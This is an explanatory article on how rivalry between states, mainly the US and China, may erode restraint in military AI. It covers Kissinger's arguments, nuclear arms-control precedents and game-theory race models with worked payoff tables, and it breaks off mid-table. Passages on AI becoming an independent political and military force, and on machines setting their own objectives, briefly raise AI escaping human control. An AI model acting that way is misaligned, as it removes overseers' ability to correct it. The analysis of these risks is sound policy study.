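# Competition between states over AI and the erosion of restraint

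## What competition over AI between states means, and what restraint means

Competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI) is a rivalry in which governments develop and adopt AI partly because they fear that another state will gain an advantage from it. The main competitors are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Russia matters mainly as a military user. Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Other states matter as suppliers. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have skills in making advanced chips, and the United States cannot easily bring those skills home, as Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen point out in *AI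 and Grand Strategy*, an essay for CSIS, a Washington research institute.

Many writers claim that this rivalry wears down restraint, and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, gave the claim one of its best-known forms. Restraint is a state's choice not to do something with AI that it could do and might gain from. A government shows restraint when it keeps an untested system out of service, for instance, or when it refuses to let software choose targets. (In debates on grand strategy, including Lonergan and Jensen's essay, the word means something else, namely fewer commitments abroad.)

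### From rivalry to lost restraint

The claim that competition over AI erodes restraint has five steps, any of which can fail. A state believes that AI confers a decisive advantage. It fears that a rival will gain that advantage first. Being careful then makes the state more likely to fall behind, because it takes time. The state accepts risks or practices that it would otherwise reject. The rival sees this and does the same.

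Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This belief is strongest among people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans. Such a system might help to design its own successor, which could turn a short lead into a very long one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat this as uncertain but possible, and argue that the possibility alone could set off an arms race.

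Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and unwritten know-how. For the chain to hold, a government only has to believe that a lead would last, since even a mistaken belief can hurry it just as much.

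Uncertainty increases states' fear of coming second. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about who is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly argues that so many statistics are available that a selective choice of them can support almost any story. Vice President JD Vance has already used the fear of losing to argue against caution, warning that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning Chinese AI.

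A government that tests an AI system for another six months loses time, and if it has a rival, its position relative to that rival may also weaken. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), one of several game models of this problem, expresses a state's security as U = a − ψb. Here a is the state's own AI capability, b is the rival's capability, and ψ, a number above zero, is the intensity of the rivalry. If the state pauses while the rival carries on, b rises and U falls, however much safer the state's own systems have become.

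That result depends on a formula in which safety has no value of its own, but armed forces do value it, because an unreliable weapon is a poor one. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, even though it is often larger, heavier or harder to use. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat the pressure to field unsafe systems in smaller wars as depending on how much safety reduces performance and how much commanders value predictability. Neither quantity is well known for current AI.

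A clear official example of accepting risk is a memo of 9 January 2026, in which the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its commanders that "speed wins" and that they should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do.

There is less evidence that the rival responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom on safety, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the American memo shows one state lowering its own standards, but no spiral so far. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race could itself provoke the rival's response, because each side sees the other's new investment as proof of aggressive intent.

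### The security dilemma

This feedback is an instance of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. The dilemma can arise even when neither side wants a conflict. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, but if both did, Britain would have paid for a railway without improving its position. The memo did not mention that both could choose not to build.

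In a simple hypothetical example, two navies patrol the same strait. Country A fits its ships with AI software that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an officer's order, and intends it only as defence. A's ships now react in a second, while Country B's crews need perhaps twenty, and B's missiles deter A less than before. B automates its ships too. Because waiting has begun to look dangerous, B then lets the software also fire on ships that launch missiles, and A does the same. Neither navy has gained an advantage, and a radar error can now start an exchange of fire before any officer has looked at a screen.

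In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond to rivals whose machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre points out that ships and bases already rely on automation for close defence against rockets and missiles, but he sees danger in extending it to wider areas of war. He compares this with stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes and regulators have imposed "circuit breakers" that halt trading. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on circuit breakers themselves.

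Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on what a state would lose if it held back and the other side did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. The dispute over whether AI advances leak to rivals or give a lasting lead matters so much for this reason. Waiting is reckless if a lead of a few months is decisive, but if states can copy most of their rivals' advances within months, a government can finish its tests and still catch up.

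### What counts as an arms race

A security dilemma can exist without an arms race. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which is abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time. The growth must come from competition between the states rather than from domestic causes, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for some kind of rapid build-up.

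Scharre concluded that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions for an arms race in 2021, but that their spending on military AI was far too small to qualify. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described the contest as being over which armed forces can best adopt the technology. "AI arms competition" is therefore a safer term than "AI arms race". However, spending is a poor guide to restraint, because a military that skips a test spends less.

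### Why AI is hard to treat as a weapon

Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, as a general-purpose technology with military uses among many others. Two governments can agree to build fewer missiles without affecting their hospitals or banks, because missiles have only one purpose, but a limit on AI may affect much of the civilian economy. A civilian advance in AI can also alarm a foreign military, even if nobody designed it for war.

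Companies do most AI development. Amazon alone invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to CSIS, and the large technology firms spent far more than most states budget for national security. These firms work for profit, and CEPA observes that the leading ones are not building weapons. Armed forces obtain the technology from them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements with eight leading AI companies that the Department of War announced in May. A government may therefore restrain its armed forces while AI development at home advances rapidly, or relax military standards even if no new technology has been invented.

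AI also consists largely of software, which people can copy and change quickly. The American company Anthropic has reported that three Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models in order to train their own. Such copying helps rivals catch up. Software also complicates verification, which means checking that another state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they may be unable to tell a new version of a targeting program from the old one from the outside.

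### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint in development concerns how fast a state builds AI and how thoroughly it tests what it builds. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has moved to reduce it. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official military page, he calls barriers in "test and evaluation" operational risks and announces a team that can waive requirements not set by statute. Looser procedures make it easier to skip a test, though they do not prove that any particular system went untested.

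Restraint in deployment concerns what a state puts into service. The January memo requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A more restrained military would hold a model back until it had passed trials under realistic conditions. Slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing. Scharre recalls that the F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, although the programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

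Once armed forces have an AI system, restraint means limits on which targets it may attack and rules on when a person must approve. The main concern is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Human control can mean anything from approving each shot to being able to switch a system off, and governments disagree about what it requires.

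A state can also accept limits from outside, such as a treaty or foreign inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a demanding example because its members admit inspectors to chemical plants. The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose decisions need consensus. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that Xi and Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but so far this is only an agreement to talk, which doesn't itself limit either state. Companies build the technology, so they can also set limits on how states use it. The January memo rejects such limits. It calls for models free of usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications, and for "any lawful use" wording in contracts.

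A government can loosen one kind of restraint while it tightens another. The United States did so in 2026, when it weakened its testing requirements in January and endorsed human involvement in major military decisions in November.

### Telling rivalry from other causes

Four questions help to decide whether rivalry has eroded a government's restraint in a particular case:

1. Did restraint fall, and in which of its forms?
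2. Did the change follow something that a rival did?
3. Did officials give the rival as their reason?
4. Could something else explain the change?

The last question is easy to neglect. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign competitor was involved.

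The memo of January 2026 is mixed evidence that competition between states erodes restraint. It reduced restraint in development, at least on paper, by listing test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and it invokes a race with "adversaries" throughout. Yet it names no foreign state, cites no foreign act that prompted it, and traces the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector. Impatience with slow procurement would also explain much of the memo. In 2021, Scharre was already describing officials who wanted to speed up a "sclerotic bureaucracy".

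Stated reasons for competing should be treated with caution, since a foreign threat is a convenient argument for things people want anyway. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race gives some AI companies an excuse for neglecting safety. The motives behind promises of restraint can be just as unclear. When two nuclear powers declare that humans will decide on nuclear launches, they may be acting out of fear of each other's machines, or each may simply not want to leave that decision to a computer.

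## The argument and historical comparisons in Kissinger's writings on AI

Henry Kissinger believed that rivals can limit a dangerous technology without trusting each other's motives, because he had watched the United States and the Soviet Union do so with nuclear weapons. He came to AI late. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled trying to avoid a lecture on the subject when Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

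Kissinger set out his argument in four co-authored works. He wrote the book *The Age of AI* (2021) with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and the Foreign Affairs article *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He wrote a second book, *Genesis* (2024), with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. It came out a year after Kissinger's death, as did a related essay, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

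Kissinger argued in these works that a power that holds back alone leaves the world less balanced and no safer, but also that unlimited competition ends in catastrophe. He therefore proposed that the rivals limit themselves together, and much of the dispute about his argument is over whether they can.

### Why one state should not stop alone

In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write that if the United States and its allies halted work on military AI, "the result would not be a more peaceful world". They argue that other states would still develop the most powerful strategic weapons, with less regard for democratic accountability. The reasoning rests on the balance of power, the idea that peace lasts while no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger said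 the first aim of any government in its dealings with others is that nobody should reach a "hegemonial position". Schmidt wanted the United States to reach human-like general intelligence first, so that no other country could use it against Americans.

Taken alone, this is an argument for racing. The three authors resist that conclusion partly because nobody can tell what winning would mean. They ask, "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?", in a passage Gardels quotes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. A state that cannot measure its lead keeps building because it never knows when the lead is large enough.

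Their remedies are mostly rules for behaviour in a crisis. Leaders of rival states should talk regularly and compare their military doctrines. Nuclear powers should protect their command systems against cyberattack, and adversaries should agree on ways to allow more time for decisions when tension is high. People must bear final responsibility for using advanced weapons. The leading AI powers should also keep the most destructive uses away from others, through an effort "backed by diplomacy and the threat of force". None of this would slow the development of AI in the United States or China. The book's two claims are compatible because its proposals restrain the use of AI but do very little to restrain its development.

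Kissinger thought that even talking to a rival about the dangers of AI was difficult, because a government that warns its rival about a danger may have to describe something the rival has not thought of, and so teach it a new way to attack or defend.

### Europe before 1914

Kissinger used the First World War to illustrate how unlimited competition ends. In a May 2023 interview with The Economist, reported in *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China...* (Bove, 2023), he called relations between the United States and China "the classic pre-World War I situation". He said that each side had convinced itself that the other was a strategic danger, that neither had much room for political concessions, and that any disturbance could have catastrophic consequences.

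In an essay on the war in Ukraine, quoted in New Oxford Review's *Peace, They Rarely Say*, Kissinger wrote that Europe's leaders "sleepwalked" into the First World War and that its nations were "insufficiently familiar with how technology had enhanced their respective military forces". He asked today's leaders to consider autonomous weapons with that history in mind.

The comparison with 1914 fits the worry that governments will deploy AI before they understand what it does in battle. It does not show that competition made the powers of 1914 drop precautions they would otherwise have taken, so it supports the claim that rivalry is dangerous more than the claim that rivalry erodes restraint. Kissinger also thought the parallel was incomplete. He told The Economist that powers like these had always ended in military confrontation, but that mutual assured destruction and AI made the present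 case abnormal.

Nuclear weapons give today's leaders a reason for caution that leaders in 1914 lacked, but AI makes planning harder. Kissinger told CBS that in earlier arms races "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail", whereas AI was "a totally new problem intellectually" (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*).

### What the nuclear age taught

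Kissinger and Allison take two lessons from the Cold War, one from a slow success and one from a failure, the Baruch Plan. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, proposed sharing the American atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain. Dean Acheson, then at the State Department, turned this into a plan under which only a UN authority would possess atomic weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs and share its secrets, and all states would give up making weapons and weapons-grade material. President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the UN in 1946 to negotiate the plan, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it. The Soviet Union had its own bomb three years later.

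The two authors conclude that plans requiring leading states to subordinate their sovereignty fail. They put three proposals about AI in this class: Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's idea of a global governing body. This is too sweeping, because a state gives up far less by pausing for six months than by handing its atomic bombs to the UN, and the failure of the larger demand doesn't show that the smaller one would fail.

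Arms control succeeded slowly. Even while each sought superiority, the two superpowers informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own people from fallout. Mutual assured destruction then gave them a stronger reason to hold back, since neither could attack without being destroyed in return. By 1962 American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Treaties on missile defences and launchers followed in 1972.

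Allison's *The National Insecurity of AI*, written a year after the joint article, explains why the superpowers cooperated despite being enemies. Each would have liked a nuclear monopoly, but failing that, it preferred having one nuclear rival to having several. Both therefore wanted to stop the bomb from spreading to more states, and their cooperation helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Each also had an interest in the safety of the other's weapons. When American engineers invented electronic locks to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, Washington benefited if Moscow had similar locks.

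Kissinger and Allison saw the same opportunity for the United States and China, which they called the only two AI superpowers. But the nuclear record is less reassuring than their account of it. The United States and the Soviet Union limited particular dangers while their arsenals grew to a peak of more than 60,000 weapons. They had also seen nuclear weapons used before they tried to limit them. Schmidt pointed out in 2021 that American strategists worked out their doctrines after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first Soviet test, and he wanted the conversation about AI to come before a tragedy.

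### Three differences from nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison identify three important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. One is that private companies develop AI. Governments led nuclear research and could bind themselves by signing a treaty, but a government that promises restraint in AI must first control its own firms. These companies compete fiercely, and Kissinger and Allison expect them to give national interests too little weight when weighing risk against reward. Allison later called nationalising the leading American companies "sheer fantasy". Without a major catastrophe, he expected Washington to have no more success in limiting AI than it had with social media.

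AI also involves few physical objects that can be counted. Limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could check what the other was doing. But much of the progress in AI happens in people's heads and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly observe when an army starts using it.

The remaining difference is that arms control took decades, while AI spreads too fast for long negotiations. Kissinger and Allison therefore conclude that states must agree on limits before they build AI into their security and before machines begin to set their own objectives. In 2023, some experts expected machines to begin doing so within five years.

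Limits on military AI are easier to accept before a state depends on it. For example, a state with no AI in its missile-warning system gives up little by promising to keep it out. Once it has rebuilt the system around AI, the same promise means removing equipment that its officers rely on and trusting a rival to remove equipment that outsiders cannot see. By 2026 the chance to agree on limits before adoption had partly passed, at least for the United States, whose forces were already using AI to find targets in Iran.

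The article's practical proposals fit these differences badly. Kissinger and Allison wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk privately in November 2023 and then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. At home, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, such as tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. Formal negotiations would eventually produce an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These steps would take a long time, although they argue that AI leaves no time for lengthy talks. Nuclear inspectors also have material to measure, and an AI agency would need an equivalent. Kissinger and Allison come close to providing one when they ask the commission to monitor the computing capacity that companies use for training, since chips and data centres are physical objects. But they do not develop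 this into a way for one state to check another.

### Has a great power ever held back?

The pessimistic half of the 2023 article rests on Kissinger and Allison's claim that no great power has ever declined to develop a new technology that it feared a rival might use against its survival and security. Their evidence is that Britain and France built nuclear weapons even though the United States protected them. Allison repeated the claim in 2024, when he reported that American security experts were almost unanimous that the United States must keep its lead in AI.

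A counterexample would be a great power that believed a rival could use a technology against it but still declined to develop that technology, or stopped developing it. The rival must also have made no commitment in return. The 1972 treaty on missile defences does not count, because each superpower gave something up in exchange for the other's promise. A state that dropped a weapon because it did not work would not count either.

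The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 comes close to being a counterexample. President Nixon, whose national security adviser was Kissinger, gave them up without waiting for a Soviet promise to do the same. A defender of the claim could reply that the United States gave up these weapons only after developing them, and that its survival did not depend on them because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

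Both replies are fair, but they leave a much narrower claim, that great powers do not give up a technology when they have no other way to counter it. This applies to AI only if a state that lags in AI could not defend itself by other means, including nuclear deterrence, and nobody has established that.

Kissinger and Allison note that American promises of protection persuaded key allies not to build their own nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy expected 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, but Allison counts nine today. States that feared a rival could go without nuclear weapons when an ally protected them, although Kissinger doubted that this would last. In 2023 he said Japan was heading towards becoming a nuclear power within five years.

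Even if the claim is true, it concerns only whether a state develops a technology. It is no reason to think that a government must skip tests or let software choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both built nuclear weapons and fitted them with locks to prevent unauthorized use.

### Genesis and the idea that machines could keep the peace

In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt expect governments to move as fast as they can on AI, for fear that coming second could mean perpetual servitude, as Reiss (2025) reports in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*. They write that the arrival of superintelligence brings "a security dilemma of existential nature". They think humanity has at most a decade to get things right.

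Reiss picks out two proposals for cooperation: an international body with authority over states that would license and regulate AI production facilities, and a protocol between the United States and China for jointly managing the dangers. The first proposal revives much of the Baruch Plan, which Kissinger had cited only a year earlier as a model that failed. Kissinger and his co-authors may have disagreed about such measures. Coleman writes in *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance* that Kissinger hoped for rules like those against nuclear proliferation, while Schmidt and Mundie doubted that such agreements could keep up with the technology.

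In the book, Kissinger and his co-authors also expect several superior AI systems to exist, and suggest that these, "acting as countervailing forces", might preserve an equilibrium between states better than people can. They believe some risks of AI "can be managed successfully only by AI itself". Losey, in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, quotes these passages, along with a comparison to a divorcing couple who accept a mediator because neither trusts the other. In 2021 Kissinger and Schmidt had wanted people to bear final responsibility in a crisis, but in this book they were willing to let machines do some of the restraining.

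The related Foreign Affairs essay, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is less hopeful. It expects countries to keep some stability through shared norms as long as people remain the main actors, even with AI advising them. If AI becomes in practice an independent political and military force, the essay predicts "a new, uncharted disequilibrium" in place of the old balance of power. This is compatible with the more hopeful position only if AI systems can keep the peace between states without becoming independent actors. That is hard to imagine, because the states most able to build such a mediator are the parties to the dispute, and a mediator that either side controls would not be neutral.

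### Objections to the argument

Meredith Whittaker, who studies the AI industry, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticized the politics of the first book in a 2021 review for The American Prospect. They argued that Cold War language about China serves large technology companies by making them seem too important to regulate or break up. Schmidt had just chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended $40 billion of federal investment and warned that China might eclipse the United States. He then founded a private successor, which he said was modelled on a project Kissinger led in the 1950s. Kissinger had used that project to argue for much higher military spending. Kissinger and Allison later cited Schmidt's commission as a model for the one they wanted.

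Schmidt also has money at stake. He runs the rocket company Relativity Space, and he discloses in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* that he has invested in Anthropic, whose models the US military has used. These interests do not make his arguments wrong, but the warning against one country halting AI development alone favours spending on AI companies, so readers have reason to ask for independent evidence of the threat. The case for binding limits agreed with China runs against his interest, since such limits would probably cost those companies money.

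Marc Rotenberg, who leads a research centre on AI policy, challenges the assumption that nobody can stop AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he quotes the claim from *The Age of AI* that attempts to halt development would "merely cede the future" to bolder people. He answers that governments have been making choices all along. The G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, backed guidelines on AI in 2019. Those guidelines are voluntary, so they are better evidence that rivals can agree on principles than that rivals will give up an advantage.

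Others doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons itself. Like Scharre, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) treats AI as an enabling technology comparable to the combustion engine. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a great power would forgo AI, because no state would forgo engines either, although states can still refuse particular uses.

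The most damaging objection to Kissinger's hope of cooperation is that it lacks a mechanism. Reiss asks how a supranational body would ensure compliance and punish violators, and why other states would accept a permanently inferior position under an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. Kissinger and Allison's own account partly supports this objection, since they attribute nuclear limits to verification but describe AI as very hard to observe. The fear that drove nuclear restraint is also weaker for AI. Both superpowers knew what a nuclear war would do to them, while Allison concedes that no one knows how likely the worst risks of AI are.

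Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. Schmidt acknowledged in November 2025 that AI has nothing like the international limits on exporting enriched uranium. Earlier that year he co-wrote a paper proposing that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

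### Ferguson's case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, extends the nuclear comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He likens the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

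Ferguson's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software. He estimated that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China did, and that Chinese leaders could rationally fear a crippling cyberattack in the meantime. They might therefore act first. For instance, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, and so begin to take control of the island's chip factories without an invasion. In this account, the danger comes more from the weaker side's fear of waiting than from careless engineering on either side.

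Ferguson therefore calls for détente, an easing of tension like that between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. He wants the American and Chinese governments to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons, and he wants the companies to agree not to release ever more advanced models to the public. The Soviet Union put off arms-control talks until it had caught up, but he argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. The United States should want an agreement too, because it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024 and can't easily afford an unlimited arms race.

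The Baruch Plan is an awkward precedent for this advice. In 1946 the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable, and it rejected the American offer and built its own bomb. A state that signs an agreement while behind may make its inferiority permanent. China has a further reason to wait if the American lead is short, and Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

Ferguson answers that the United States must also restrain itself, but he sees less sign of this now than under Truman and quotes the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". If the Soviet case is the better guide, China will become more willing to accept limits as it catches up.

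## Models in which rivalry leads states to cut safety

Historical comparisons cannot easily isolate the effect of rivalry on caution, because the powers of 1914 or 1946 differed from today's in many other ways. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes this easier. Researchers describe a race using a few quantities, such as how far ahead one side is and how much the other minds losing, and work out what rational governments would do. These models can show that rivalry would make governments cut safety under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold.

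### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose State A and State B are each developing a powerful military AI system. Each can hold back by finishing its safety tests before putting the system into service, or race by skipping them. A state that races alone gets its system first. If both race, neither gains a lead and both risk an accident. The numbers below are invented and only their order matters, with 4 as a state's best outcome and 1 as its worst. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

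| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model, two states, A and B, each choose whether to race to develop AI or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

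A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so better information about B's intentions would not help. A promise would not help either, because each state would gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, in which states cannot assure others that they will keep a promise once they would gain by breaking it.

This result depends on the order of the payoffs. If a state feared an accident with its own untested system enough to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, the 3 and the 4 would swap, and racing would no longer be its best reply to restraint. The game would then be a trust dilemma, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues is the better description of a race to superintelligence.

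### How much safety the leader gives up

The table allows only two choices, but real governments can choose how much to test. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the level of safety vary continuously. In its model, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

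The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

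Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them Δ. The leader's safety follows in four steps:

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. If the laggard accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the laggard.
2. To win instead, the laggard must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
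3. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If Δ is at least e, it can afford full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. They explain that at this level the second team's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk it would have to take.

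With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 percent. To be fully safe, the leader needs a lead of 1 when enmity is 1, but only 0.4 when enmity is 0.4.

In this model, a team with no rival would choose full safety because it would win anyway. Competition therefore causes the entire fall in safety from 1 to Δ/e, even though the leader wants to be careful and never falls behind. The model is the clearest formal version of the claim that rivalry erodes restraint in development and deployment. It does not cover human control of weapons or the acceptance of treaties.

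The model also gives an extreme result when neither team has a lead, with zero safety and certain disaster however slight the enmity. Each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, until neither has any safety left to cut. One team cannot prevent the disaster by being careful alone, because its reckless rival would then win and cause it. Real governments would presumably look for a way to stop, but the model does not include negotiation or a joint decision to abandon the project.

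Enmity depends partly on how the winner uses its prize. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner must donate half, and every company values the donated money as highly as money it keeps. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.5, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead doubles its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. States could in principle share the benefits of AI in the same way. But Bova and colleagues worry that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, and no court would have authority over a state with a decisive lead.

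### More competitors and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when more teams join and when teams know more about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
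|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

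The number of teams matters for the argument about states because the United States alone has several companies building frontier AI. Under this model, much of the danger would remain if China dropped out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a later paper on companies by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly shows that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

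Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk. A team that sees a rival just behind it has good reason to think that cutting safety a little will decide the race, while a team that knows no one's capability has no particular reason to think so. However, when enmity is weak and µ is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.4, two teams face a 73 percent risk if they know both capabilities and an 82 percent risk if each knows only its own.

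This result applies only to knowledge of how capable a rival is. It seems to count against openness between rivals, which diplomats often recommend as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step to reduce misunderstanding), but it is not evidence against verification. Nobody in the model can agree to be safe, so there is no agreement to check.

### What the rivalry coefficient adds

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu) treats the AI arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's payoff is U = a − ψb, where a is its own capability, b is its rival's, and ψ is the rivalry coefficient. Catalini, Hui and Wu add the explicit condition that work on alignment slows the growth of capability. They conclude that competing states will push alignment down towards the lowest level that is still viable.

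Suppose that a state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 8 if it is careful. Its security is then:

| Choices | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival is careful | 6 | −2 |
| Both are careful | 4 | −4 |
| Both race | 5 | −5 |
| It is careful, the rival races | 3 | −7 |

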